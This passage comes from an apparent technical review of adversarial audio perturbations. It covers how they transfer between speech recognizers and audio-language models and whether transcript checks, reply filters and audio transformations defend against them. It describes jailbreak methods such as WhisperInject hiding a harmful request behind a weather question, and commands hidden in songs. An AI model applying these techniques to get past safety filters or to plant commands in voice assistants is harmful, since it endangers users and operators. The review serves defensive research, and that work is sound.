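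The two attacks were about equally loud in this case, at 25 and 23 decibels, so loudness doesn't explain the difference, but the method might. The targeted attack lowers the limit on the perturbation each time it succeeds, which leaves little margin for the perturbation to work on a second model. An encoder-only attack that imitates speech could also do better, but Olivier and Raj didn't try one.

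In the wav2vec 2.0 rows, surprisingly, roughly 40% to 50% of the chosen sentence carried over between recognizers that came from the same pretrained encoder. Some of it carried over even from the large model to the base model, which differed in size and initial weights. Olivier and Raj believed this was the first targeted attack to transfer between speech recognizers, and they suspected that self-supervised pretraining was the cause.

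### Self-supervised pretraining as an exception

Self-supervised pretraining uses unlabelled recordings. Developers typically hide parts of the sound and train the network to predict them from the rest, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj followed up the wav2vec 2.0 result with a stronger attack on a wider range of recognizers.

The experiment used 85 short audiobook recordings, each perturbed toward an unrelated target sentence of similar length. The perturbation calculation combined the losses of two recognizers, wav2vec 2.0 large and HuBERT large, and used a third to decide which version of the perturbation to keep. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 30 decibels. The table shows nine of the twelve recognizers not used in the calculation.

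| Recognizer | Data for self-supervised pretraining | Chosen words produced | Spoken words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT extra-large | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM base | Libri-Light, VoxPopuli and GigaSpeech | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| M-CTC large | None | 7.5% | 76.4% |
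| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |

"Chosen words produced" is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so partial matches count toward the score. A score of 80.9% doesn't mean that four in five sentences matched exactly.

The last four rows show the gap between errors and chosen words most clearly. These recognizers output almost none of the attacker's sentence, and some of the few matches may be common words that appeared by chance. Yet they got most of the spoken words wrong, even though all of them except M-CTC have error rates below 4% on clean speech. The attack was designed to produce a particular sentence, and these errors were a side effect.

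To check that pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models with and without it, scoring matching characters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences match on 15% to 20% of characters. Scores were 25% to 47% between pretrained models that differed in size or pretraining data, all fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech. They never exceeded about 11% between a pretrained model and one without pretraining, and were around 20% between two models without pretraining.

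Pretrained recognizers also tend to be more accurate, but that does not seem to explain the result. A pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech had a word error rate of 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of the base model without pretraining. Perturbations from the large pretrained models still scored about 43% on the pretrained one. Transfer also depended on dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. When the researchers turned it off while computing the perturbation, the attack worked faster on the attacked model but no longer transferred.

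Their explanation starts with the redundancy of speech. People can understand a recording with most of its frequencies filtered out, so a network trained only to transcribe can rely on some of the available cues, and two networks may use different ones. A network trained to predict hidden parts of the sound has to learn many more of its features, so two such networks should have more features in common. An attack with a precise target needs many shared features to work on both.

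Olivier and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say the overlap would be difficult to measure. Similar training data probably also contributes. The attacked models were trained on Libri-Light, a collection of audiobook recordings, and the six most vulnerable recognizers were also trained on audiobooks. The two recognizers pretrained on other or more varied data produced only about a fifth of the chosen words.

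This exception doesn't cover Whisper, because Whisper was trained on recordings paired with transcripts. The finding is more relevant when an audio-language model such as SpeechGPT, which uses HuBERT, processes the same recording as a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer. Even then, it applies only if the attacker has chosen the words the recognizer should output.

### Removing a word and adding one

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TransAudio*, narrowed the target to a single word, which their attack deletes, inserts or replaces while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using 100 audiobook recordings, they computed the English perturbations on one open recognizer and tested them on another and on three commercial services. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

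| Recognizer tested | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open recognizer | 62 | 51 | 31 |
| Google | 80 | 11 | 6 |
| Tencent | 78 | 26 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 77 | 12 | 5 |

A deletion counted as a success whenever the word was missing from the transcript, whatever the recognizer wrote in its place. Insertion and substitution succeeded only if the recognizer wrote the attacker's word. Qi and colleagues explain that insertion is harder than deletion because it has to add information, and substitution is harder still because it also has to suppress the original word. On the commercial services, the main drop in success was between deletion and insertion.

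The perturbations were very loud. On the open recognizer, the average signal-to-noise ratios were about 2 to 8 decibels, so noise alone may have made some of the words disappear. The study has no comparison with random noise to show how many. But noise can't explain the low substitution rates. Google's service wrote the replacement word only 6% of the time, even though the perturbations were this loud and the attack began with a synthetic recording of that word.

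### Commands hidden in songs

Targeted transfer can work much better than this. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, hid ten commands, such as "turn off the light", in songs. Their method, ZQ-Attack, never queries the recognizer it targets. It produced all ten commands on four online services, 16 open recognizers and Whisper large-v3. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the command exactly, ignoring capitals. The average signal-to-noise ratio on the online services was about 22 decibels.

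A command counted as a success if at least one of the recordings made for it worked, so all ten commands could succeed even if many of the recordings failed. On average, 99% of the recordings worked on a medium-sized Conformer-Transducer but only 16% worked on Citrinet, both of which are open recognizers. On Whisper's large model, 90% of the recordings for "call my wife" worked.

This is a strong result because the four recognizers used in the calculation were small Nvidia models not derived from Whisper. The attack's starting point probably explains much of it. ZQ-Attack mixes a synthetic voice speaking the command into the song, finds the lowest volume at which all four recognizers still transcribe the command, and then optimizes the sound. The perturbation starts as faint speech, which any good recognizer might pick up. Fang and colleagues noticed that more accurate recognizers tended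 to be easier to fool, and suggest that such recognizers are better at detecting subtle sounds.

Using several recognizers also helped. The attack produced 81% of the commands on average with one recognizer and 99% with two. With four, it produced all of them with a fainter perturbation. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner's method produced none of the ten commands on the online services. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) likewise identifies overfitting to the attacked model as the reason perturbations lose their effect on unseen ones.

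Fang and colleagues had 38 people listen to the recordings. Through loudspeakers, listeners reported speech in the background in 15% of responses and identified 4% of the commands after hearing them twice. Through noise-cancelling headphones, the figures rose to 46% and 23%. So the sound kept enough of the spoken command for some people to understand it under good conditions, but most listeners missed it.

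Research from 2026 has also pursued the easier goal of causing errors. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) aims for a high error rate on an unseen recognizer while people still hear the original speech. Nafez and colleagues also aimed only for errors, and their perturbations carried over from public recognizers to fine-tuned copies.

### A jailbreak has no target transcript

An attacker optimizes a jailbreak sound to change the audio-language model's reply, so any change to a separate recognizer's transcript is a side effect. The recognizer may transcribe the spoken words correctly or make mistakes, but it has almost no chance of producing a particular false sentence that would suit the attacker.

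The error rates in these experiments probably overstate that side effect. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj pushed recognizers toward a different sentence, so the perturbation had to suppress the spoken words. A jailbreak can leave those words almost untouched, as Wang and colleagues' frequency-restricted perturbation did on Qwen2-Audio.

Target precision may also help explain why jailbreaks transfer unevenly between audio-language models. The attacker computes the perturbation to produce one exact opening to the reply, but the judge counts any harmful reply as a success, so a second model can comply in its own words. For a model that only narrowly refuses a request, the attack is closer to an untargeted one.

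An attacker who wants both a harmful reply and a particular transcript has to include a recognizer's loss when optimizing the audio. If the recognizer's weights are private, the attacker also has to solve the harder problem of making chosen words transfer. ZQ-Attack shows that this is possible for short commands, using several surrogate recognizers and a perturbation that starts as speech. None of these transfer studies tried to obtain a jailbreak and a chosen transcript from the same recording.

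Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack does target spoken words, but only in the output of one encoder. ZQ-Attack starts with the phrase in the sound itself, as faint speech that another recognizer can pick up whatever its design. A recognizer is much less likely to transcribe a phrase that exists only in the vectors of an unrelated encoder.

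## Recognizers built on different designs

An operator can choose a recognizer whose encoder is unrelated to the audio-language model's. The two models share no weights, but both learned from speech, so a perturbation may disturb both. In experiments transferring perturbations between unrelated recognizers, the results ranged from almost no extra errors to most of the words being wrong. Much of that variation comes from how the attacker altered the sound.

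### What can differ between two recognizers

Whisper converts audio to a log-mel spectrogram, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT pass the raw samples through trained convolutional layers. The spectrogram records the energy in each frequency band but not the phase, which is the position of a wave within its cycle. If a perturbation affects a waveform network through phase, or through details finer than a mel band, much of it may be lost before Whisper's encoder. A perturbation made for Whisper probably loses less when it is given to a waveform network, because changing the band energies also changes the waveform.

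The recognizers also trained on different tasks. Whisper learned to reproduce transcripts. In pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 learned to pick the correct representation of a hidden stretch of sound from among wrong ones, and HuBERT learned to predict which cluster of similar sounds a hidden stretch belonged to. Different tasks may lead networks to rely on different cues in the speech.

CTC recognizers and Whisper also differ in their output stages. A perturbation that changes a character for a few frames directly damages a CTC transcript, whereas Whisper's decoder can sometimes recover the word from context. The decoder can also add errors by inventing text, as Nafez and colleagues observed.

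In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah and colleagues tested some of these factors one at a time. On DeepSpeech, targeted transfer stayed at 0% no matter which component they changed, so they built tiny recognizers, with about 250,000 weights, for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies of each version and counted how often a perturbation made for one copy produced the attacker's chosen number in another.

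| Version of the tiny recognizer | Targeted transfer between copies |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Trained layers instead of fixed spectral features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| More words per recording | 4% |

The recurrent network hindered transfer considerably, and neither Whisper nor wav2vec 2.0 has one. But the experiment compared copies of the same design, so it doesn't show how well a perturbation transfers when one recognizer has a component that the other lacks. An operator who adds a recognizer of a different design is in that situation.

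### Separate training on a similar input

Some recognizers have unrelated weights but much the same structure. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, computed untargeted perturbations on two small Whisper models and on three sizes of Speech2Text. They used 500 audiobook recordings and set the perturbations at about 30 decibels. Speech2Text is a separately trained encoder-decoder recognizer, and both families took 80 frequency bands as input in this experiment.

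Perturbations made with ordinary projected gradient descent caused word error rates of 17% to 53% on models of other sizes in the same family. The rates were 14% to 21% when perturbations made on Whisper were tested on Speech2Text, and 9% to 18% in the other direction. On clean speech the rates were 3% to 6%, and white noise at the same level as the perturbations barely changed them. Separate training therefore removed much of the effect, but not all of it.

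When Gao and colleagues confined the perturbation to the part of the recording that contained speech, the rates between the two families rose to between 19% and 36%. The perturbations most damaging to Whisper came from the largest Speech2Text model, so testing with a small surrogate may overstate how well a different family resists attack.

### From waveform recognizers to Whisper

The difference in design is larger between Whisper and the recognizers wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tested transfer among all three with an attack on live speech. A small network takes the first one to four seconds of a recording and a language model's prediction of the next words, and produces three seconds of perturbation for speech the attacker hasn't yet heard.

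The speech in those three seconds had 100 times the energy of the perturbation, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. Xie and colleagues trained the network against either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT and tried twelve combinations of listening time and delay. The table gives word error rates averaged over the twelve combinations.

| Perturbation computed on | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
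| None (clean speech) | About 2% | About 2% | About 4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT | 8.4% | 19.2% | 4.4% |

Roughly 40% to 50% of the added errors carried over between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The two models have different pretraining tasks, but both take waveforms as input, use CTC output and have self-supervised pretraining. Almost nothing carried over to Whisper.

These rates cover whole recordings, but the attack altered only three seconds of each. Within those three seconds, the median error rate on HuBERT ranged from 12.5% to 55.6% for perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0. On Whisper it was 0% at every timing, so the low average isn't only due to the unaltered speech around the perturbation.

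Xie and colleagues give three plausible explanations. The first is that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to override damaged sound. The second is that Whisper's mel spectrogram and word pieces have little in common with the raw samples and characters that the attack exploits. The third is that Whisper's encoder processes a 30-second window, so it can use the clean speech before and after the perturbed part.

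The researchers didn't test any of these explanations separately, but they did try two variations of the attack. In one, they replaced the language model's prediction with wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming speech. In the other, they used a single universal perturbation. Whisper's average error rate was 4.5% with the first and 4.6% with the second. The universal perturbation raised HuBERT's error rate to 8.5%, so it could affect a recognizer it wasn't made for.

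These variations make it less likely that a flaw in one version of the attack caused the result, but they can't show which part of Whisper protects it. The 30-second window doesn't seem enough to explain the protection, because the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also combine information from across the recording. Attaching a CTC output to Whisper's encoder and repeating the test would show how much the decoder contributes to the protection.

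The study also lacks a version of the attack trained on Whisper. A network that must disturb speech it hasn't received might have little effect on Whisper even if it were trained with Whisper's gradients. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper directly and showed that some faint perturbations do fool it.

Other evidence shows that attacks can transfer between CTC and encoder-decoder recognizers. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj computed perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that were fainter than Xie and colleagues', yet made Speech2Text get most words wrong. The researchers optimized each perturbation separately, and each covered the whole recording. Xie and colleagues' result is strong evidence about a quick attack on live speech, but an attacker with a finished recording and more time can do better.

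### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC recognizers. The attack alters the output of WavLM, a self-supervised speech encoder. A vocoder network then turns the altered features into a new recording. The researchers used only Whisper-small to compute the changes.

| Recognizer | Word error rate on the altered speech |
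|---|---|
| Whisper-small, used in the calculation | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | 39.8% |

The researchers also used several established methods to add perturbations directly to the waveform. Most of these perturbations transferred poorly to the two CTC recognizers, often leaving their error rates close to those on clean speech. On average across the unseen recognizers, the feature attack raised the error rate by 26.6 percentage points more than the strongest of the other methods.

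The feature attack had more effect on recognizers with other designs than the main waveform perturbations did, even though its speech scored higher on three automatic quality measures. Differences in sound quality therefore don't explain its advantage.

One likely reason is that the feature attack is less able to exploit peculiarities of Whisper-small. When an attacker can change every sample independently, the optimization may find a pattern that affects only the attacked network. WavLM's features describe properties of speech, and the vocoder can produce only speech-like sound. The attack therefore has to change the speech itself, which every recognizer depends on, whatever its input format or decoder.

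The same restriction makes the altered speech hard to clean. A noise filter is designed to remove sounds that don't resemble speech, so it has little to remove here. The table shows how different protections affected Whisper-small's word error rate on English.

| Sound given to Whisper-small | No defense | Adversarial training | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
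| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.7% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| Strongest undefended waveform perturbation | 78.8% | 30.3% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Altered speech features | 75.4% | 71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

WaveGuard transforms the sound before transcription, while AudioPure uses a generative model to remove the perturbation. WaveGuard, AudioPure and training on adversarial examples all helped against projected gradient descent, but only WaveGuard noticeably reduced the effect of altered features. The attack also worked against defended Whisper models of other sizes. Whisper-tiny got 64.9% of words wrong after adversarial training and 54.8% wrong with WaveGuard. HuBERT's error rate stayed above 30% under every defense tested.

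People mostly understood the altered speech, which suggests that the attack didn't change the sounds that distinguish one word from another. The ten volunteers who transcribed altered recordings had a word error rate of 5.5%, similar to Whisper-small's rate on clean speech. They also judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. The recognizers evidently share some sensitivities that people lack, but the experiments don't identify them.

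Turning speech into features and back could itself cause errors. When the researchers left out the part of the calculation that makes the recognizer fail, the error rate was only 6.6%, so this conversion can explain little of the damage on the attacked model. They don't report this control separately for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

The two CTC recognizers, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, were not completely independent of the attack, because they and WavLM all come from self-supervised pretraining. Features from another kind of encoder might transfer less well to them. But Whisper-large doesn't have this connection with WavLM, and it got more words wrong than either of them. Whisper-large is related to the attacked model, so this experiment has no recognizer unrelated to both WavLM and Whisper.

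The effect also survived when the researchers played the sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it on smartphones, in a small test with 100 utterances from three people. The target recognizer got 78.2% of words wrong, against 7.5% for clean speech played and recorded in the same way. Playback changes the sample values a great deal, so this result supports the view that the attack doesn't depend on a precise pattern in the waveform.

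### A privacy tool for unknown recognizers

AudioShield protects phone and internet calls from automatic transcription. It aims to make an eavesdropper's recognizer get the words wrong while the other person on the call still understands them. The caller doesn't know which recognizer the eavesdropper uses, so the perturbation must transfer to recognizers it wasn't computed on. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), Jin, Cao and colleagues computed AudioShield's universal perturbation on DeepSpeech2, an older recognizer with a recurrent network. The tool adds the perturbation to the internal representation of a speech synthesizer, which then regenerates the caller's voice.

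The researchers tested 2,000 short recordings on Whisper, four commercial services, and two recognizers that contain language models, including Qwen-Audio, the audio-language model whose encoder started from Whisper large-v2. They counted an attempt as successful when at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong. The comparison column shows results for an older universal perturbation that is added directly to the waveform.

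| Recognizer | AudioShield's success rate | AudioShield's word error rate | Waveform perturbation's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% | 90.1% | 31.1% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 82.5% | 32.3% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% | 88.8% | 74.6% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% | 87.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77.2% | 99.5% | 45.1% |
| MooER | 80.0% | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% | 96.8% | 24.4% |

On clean recordings, the four commercial services had word error rates of 2.6% to 4.1%. A perturbation computed using only a recognizer of an old and quite different design therefore affected all seven systems. Another waveform perturbation succeeded in 50% to 70% of cases, but listeners rated its sound quality only 1.2 out of 5.

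AudioShield calculated its perturbations to push DeepSpeech2's output toward the phrase "open the door", and Jin and colleagues attribute part of the transfer to speech features from that phrase. Adding a term that made the perturbation resemble the phrase's internal representation raised the success rate on Alibaba's service from 55.1% to 81.1%. An attempt could succeed without the recognizer writing "open the door", and the published examples contain unrelated text. For example, iFlytek's service transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time".

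Most other phrases worked less well. Across ten of them, the success rate on iFlytek's service ranged from 56% to 82% and averaged 71%. The researchers excluded attempts in which a service returned nothing or a recognizer repeated a short string many times, though those outcomes would matter to an operator who depends on the transcript.

In over-the-air tests at three distances, AudioShield succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with Apple's Siri and 22 of 30 with Google Assistant, but in only 12 of 30 with Amazon's Alexa. The researchers played each recording three times and counted the best result, so a single playback would probably succeed less often.

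Jin and colleagues acknowledge that different recognizers may transcribe the same altered recording differently, which could alert an eavesdropper. An operator who compares transcripts could also use this disagreement as a warning.

AudioShield considerably reduces sound quality. Listeners rated the altered speech 2.9 out of 5 on average. The main results don't include speech that passed through the synthesizer without the perturbation, so it is unclear from them how many errors are due to the attack and how many to poor resynthesis.

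In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) later tested AudioShield against newer recognizers and some older ones, and found much lower error rates. The average word error rate was 13.9% on recordings of a single English speaker, 52.9% on English recordings of many speakers, and 27.6% on Chinese recordings. Listeners gave AudioShield 3.3 out of 5 for how well the spoken content survived.

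Better recognizers can't easily explain the whole difference, since both studies tested Whisper. Its error rate was 96.8% in the original test, but 10.4% and 42.8% on the two English collections in the later one. The recordings differed, and the size of the gap suggests that AudioShield's effect depends heavily on the speaker. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing AudioShield with their own attack, for which they report better results. AudioShield is still good evidence that a perturbation can affect many designs, but its original success rates may not hold for other speech.

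### Several designs in one calculation

Zhang and colleagues' own attack pushes the outputs of several kinds of encoder away from their values on clean speech at once. The encoders are Whisper, HuBERT and S3Tokenizer, which converts speech into discrete tokens for a language model. The attack does the same to an older set of spectral features. It uses no recognizer's decoder and no target phrase, and it tries to place the perturbation where louder speech will mask it.

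The table gives word error rates on the recordings of a single English speaker for recognizers that the researchers didn't use in the calculation. The perturbations averaged 16.3 decibels, and the random noise was slightly stronger at 15.2.

| Recognizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |
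| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |

The average over these seven recognizers was 40.6%. The paper's overall average of 61.3% is higher because it includes Whisper and HuBERT, which the attack used directly. On the English recordings of many speakers, the average for the same seven was 60.2%. The noise comparison rules out loudness as the main cause, but the perturbation was audible. Twenty listeners gave the altered audio 3.0 out of 5 for sound quality and 4.3 for how well it preserved the spoken content.

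Some of these recognizers may be related to an encoder used to calculate the adversarial sounds. GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, for example, comes from OpenAI, which also made Whisper. The results therefore show that the attack works on recognizers the attacker hasn't accessed, but not necessarily on those with unrelated designs.

To explain the transfer, Zhang and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits the encoders' gradients. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along this shared direction gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%. The full attack gave 192%, while a perturbation along what remained after removing the shared direction gave only 26%. Encoders with different inputs and training evidently share some weaknesses. However, HuBERT's gradients helped define the shared direction, so a test on an unseen recognizer would be stronger evidence.

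The researchers suggest that the encoders share a mel-spectrogram input and similar representations of speech. The shared input can't explain the result for HuBERT, which takes in the raw waveform. In another experiment, they converted perturbed recordings to mel spectrograms and back to sound, which discarded the original phase. VibeVoice-ASR still had a word error rate of 59.0%, compared with 103.9% in the main test, which skipped this step. So phase and fine detail may contribute, but a large part of the attack's effect doesn't depend on them.

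This study also tested the recordings on audio-language models. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 3.0% to 97.3% on the single-speaker recordings, so the same perturbation disrupted both an audio-language model and separate recognizers. In another test, with 100 questions about audio, the average quality of four models' answers fell from 7.6 to 5.5. The attack made the models misunderstand the audio, but the study didn't test whether it made them comply with harmful requests.

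### The value of a different design

A recognizer with a different design protects strongly against a faint waveform perturbation fitted to one model, especially when the attacker has little time to compute it. It protects less when the attacker alters features of the speech itself or uses models of several designs to compute the attack. When speech features were altered, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT still got about 40% of words wrong, too many for a safety filter to rely on their transcripts.

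A waveform recognizer such as wav2vec 2.0 differs from an audio-language model with a Whisper encoder in input, pretraining, output units and decoder. However, in Nafez and colleagues' tests with babble noise, the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model made more errors than the fine-tuned Whisper medium. An operator who chooses wav2vec 2.0 for its independence may therefore get a worse transcript when a perturbation is loud enough to act as ordinary noise.

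All the attacks compared here aimed to disrupt transcription or speech encoding, so a jailbreak of the same loudness would probably cause fewer errors in an unrelated recognizer. Jailbreaks also usually perturb the waveform using a single model's gradients, which makes transfer less likely.

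## What a transcript protects against

A changed transcript can help or hurt an attacker, depending on how the system uses it. Garbled text can hide a harmful request from a filter, but if the language model receives only the transcript, the request may not reach the model either.

In a transcript-only pipeline, the language model receives only the recognizer's text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in speech models, describes this design as still widely adopted, partly because it works with existing text models. In a transcript check, such as LiteLLM's for spoken turns, a filter reads the transcript, and if it finds nothing wrong, the audio itself goes to an audio-language model.

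The table shows what can follow from each of the four possible transcripts of a perturbed recording.

| Transcript | Transcript-only pipeline | Transcript check |
|---|---|---|
| The spoken words | The language model answers what the person said, and the perturbation has no effect | The filter judges what the person said, but if it approves, the perturbed audio goes through |
| Garbled words | The language model answers the wrong question | The filter may miss a harmful request, and the perturbed audio goes through |
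| The attacker's words | The language model may obey them | The filter can detect and block them |
| Nothing | The language model has nothing to answer | The filter has nothing to object to, so the audio goes through unless the operator treats silence as a warning |

### A harmful request spoken aloud

The AdvWave-P recordings that Chen and colleagues audited contain the harmful request as ordinary speech. If the recognizer transcribes the request correctly, a filter receives the same text as if the user had typed it. In a transcript-only pipeline, the language model also receives the request without the perturbation, so whether it refuses depends on its safety training for text.

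Garbling can hide the request from a filter, and one wrong word may be enough. Suppose someone asks "how do I make a bomb at home" and the recognizer transcribes it as "how do I make a balm at home". The word error rate is only 12.5%, but the filter receives a harmless question. In a transcript-only pipeline, the language model explains how to make a balm, but in a transcript check, the audio-language model still receives the sound and may explain how to make a bomb.

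Garbling the transcript therefore helps an attacker only if the audio still reaches the audio-language model and the model understands it. The perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on several encoders would be a poor choice, because they disrupted Qwen2-Audio's transcripts as badly as those of separate recognizers.

Developers can train a text filter to handle recognition errors. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained partly on a recognizer's transcripts of synthetic speech. This training raised the filter's average score in one comparison from 0.917 to 0.948, where 1 is perfect. The transcripts contained only ordinary recognition errors, though, and a perturbation can cause far worse ones. The system also has a separate audio filter for risks that a transcript doesn't show, such as harmful sound events.

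Neither use of a transcript stops attacks that work through wording alone. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen and colleagues had a synthetic voice read aloud jailbreak prompts written for text models. The prompts succeeded 42.7% of the time on text models but 9.1% on models that take in audio directly. Most of the prompts still worked on systems that turn the speech back into text. An operator who replaces an audio-language model with a transcript-only pipeline may therefore become less vulnerable to perturbations but more vulnerable to jailbreaks that rely on wording.

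### A harmless question with a harmful answer

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* describes WhisperInject, an attack hidden behind a spoken question about the weather. Despite its name, the attack targets audio-language models, not the Whisper recognizer. The finished recording doesn't contain the harmful request.

The attacker starts with a recording of the harmful request and perturbs its spectrogram for up to 100 steps. At each step, the model produces six candidate replies, and another language model scores their harmfulness from 1 to 10. The attacker saves the highest-scoring reply and discards the recording. The attacker then perturbs the weather question for up to 1,000 steps, until the same model gives a reply close to the saved one.

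Replies from the attacked model made much better targets than replies from another model. On 23 AdvBench requests, the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B succeeded 87.0% of the time when the targets were the model's own replies and 65.2% when they came from an uncensored text model. On Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, the rates were 69.6% and 17.4%.

The attacker has the harmful reply before making the recording, so the attack is of little use for obtaining dangerous information. The danger is that someone else's assistant gives the reply or acts on it. The researchers tested only text replies, not actions.

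The table gives the attack success rates for the five main targets. Each range covers the results from three automatic evaluators. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench (100) and AdvBench (23).

| Model | Origin of the speech encoder | JailbreakBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Whisper | 61–84% | 78–91% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Whisper | 55–81% | 78–100% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Microsoft's own | 34–73% | 70–78% |
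| Gemma 3n 4B | Google's own | 45–63% | 61–65% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | Google's own | 34–73% | 57–74% |

The attack doesn't require a Whisper-derived encoder, although the two Qwen models had the highest rates on AdvBench. A Whisper recognizer used alongside Gemma 3n would share no encoder weights with it, so the perturbation would be less likely to change the transcript than with Qwen2.5-Omni, but this hasn't been tested.

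The researchers also attacked Qwen2-Audio to compare their method with the original AdvWave. WhisperInject succeeded on 92.0% of 50 requests by one measure and 88.0% by another. AdvWave reported 89.1% and 88.4% on 520 requests, with the harmful request spoken in the recording. The margin of error is roughly ten points because the sample of 50 is small, but removing the request from the audio evidently did little to reduce the success rate. An attacker who expects a transcript check can therefore use a harmless carrier and still succeed about as often.

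If the recognizer transcribes the adversarial audio as "How's the weather today?", a pipeline that passes only the transcript to the language model defeats the attack completely, because the model receives an ordinary question without the perturbation. Using the transcript only to screen the audio fails, because the filter approves that question and the system then forwards the perturbed audio to the model. A more accurate recognizer makes this approval more likely.

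A garbled transcript would be slightly better for the operator here, because it might trigger a request for the user to repeat the question. However, few content filters would flag nonsense by itself.

A filter on the model's reply has a better chance of stopping this attack. LlamaGuard, a classifier that served as one of the three evaluators, labelled 63% to 100% of the replies unsafe, depending on the model and the benchmark. An operator who used it to filter live replies would have blocked those, at least in text form.

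*AUDIOJAILBREAK* tested the same classifier, LlamaGuard, as a defense against the paper's own attacks. When the attack aimed at harmful instructions, LlamaGuard caught 94% to 100% of the successful replies. It also flagged 50% to 100% of the unsuccessful ones, including replies that only repeated the harmful request. It caught none of the replies when the attack only made the model rudely refuse an ordinary question. A reply filter can therefore catch some attacks that a transcript check misses, but its false alarms may cause problems.

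An operator could also alter the incoming sound. The researchers changed WhisperInject recordings in several ways, without recomputing the perturbations, and remeasured the attack success rate on the 23 AdvBench requests.

| Change to the recording | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| AAC compression, 128 kilobits a second | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
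| MP3 compression, 128 kilobits a second | 69.6% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| MP3 compression, 32 kilobits a second | 43.5% | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| Resampling to 8,000 samples a second | 43.5% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Noise at 20 decibels | 73.9% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| Noise at 10 decibels | 65.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% |

A single reply changes the rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the small rise for Phi-4-Multimodal with faint noise is not meaningful. The large drops for the Qwen models are real. Resampling worked best on those models, but about one attack in seven still succeeded. MP3 compression at the higher rate had no effect on attacks against Phi-4-Multimodal. An attacker who knows about the treatment can also include it when computing the perturbation, as Sadasivan and colleagues did with time shifts and added noise.

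### A command in the transcript

Some attackers want the audio-language model to receive particular words. The encoder-only attack by Ziv and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio transcribe unrelated speech as "unlock the door". If such a phrase also appeared in a separate recognizer's transcript, a filter checking that transcript could catch the command before the audio-language model followed it. But in a pipeline that passes only the transcript to a language model, that model would receive the command as the user's own words and might carry it out.

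A filter for harmful content may still approve the command, since "unlock the door" is a normal thing to say to a voice assistant. To block the command, the operator also needs a rule about actions. For example, the assistant could repeat the command and wait for confirmation before unlocking anything. This would help in a transcript-only pipeline too, as long as the attacker can't fake the confirmation in the same way.

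An attacker who knows that a system uses only transcripts can also attack the recognizer directly. Fang and colleagues hid commands in songs that fooled commercial recognizers, and they did so without querying those recognizers. Withholding the audio from the language model therefore does not protect against a false transcript.

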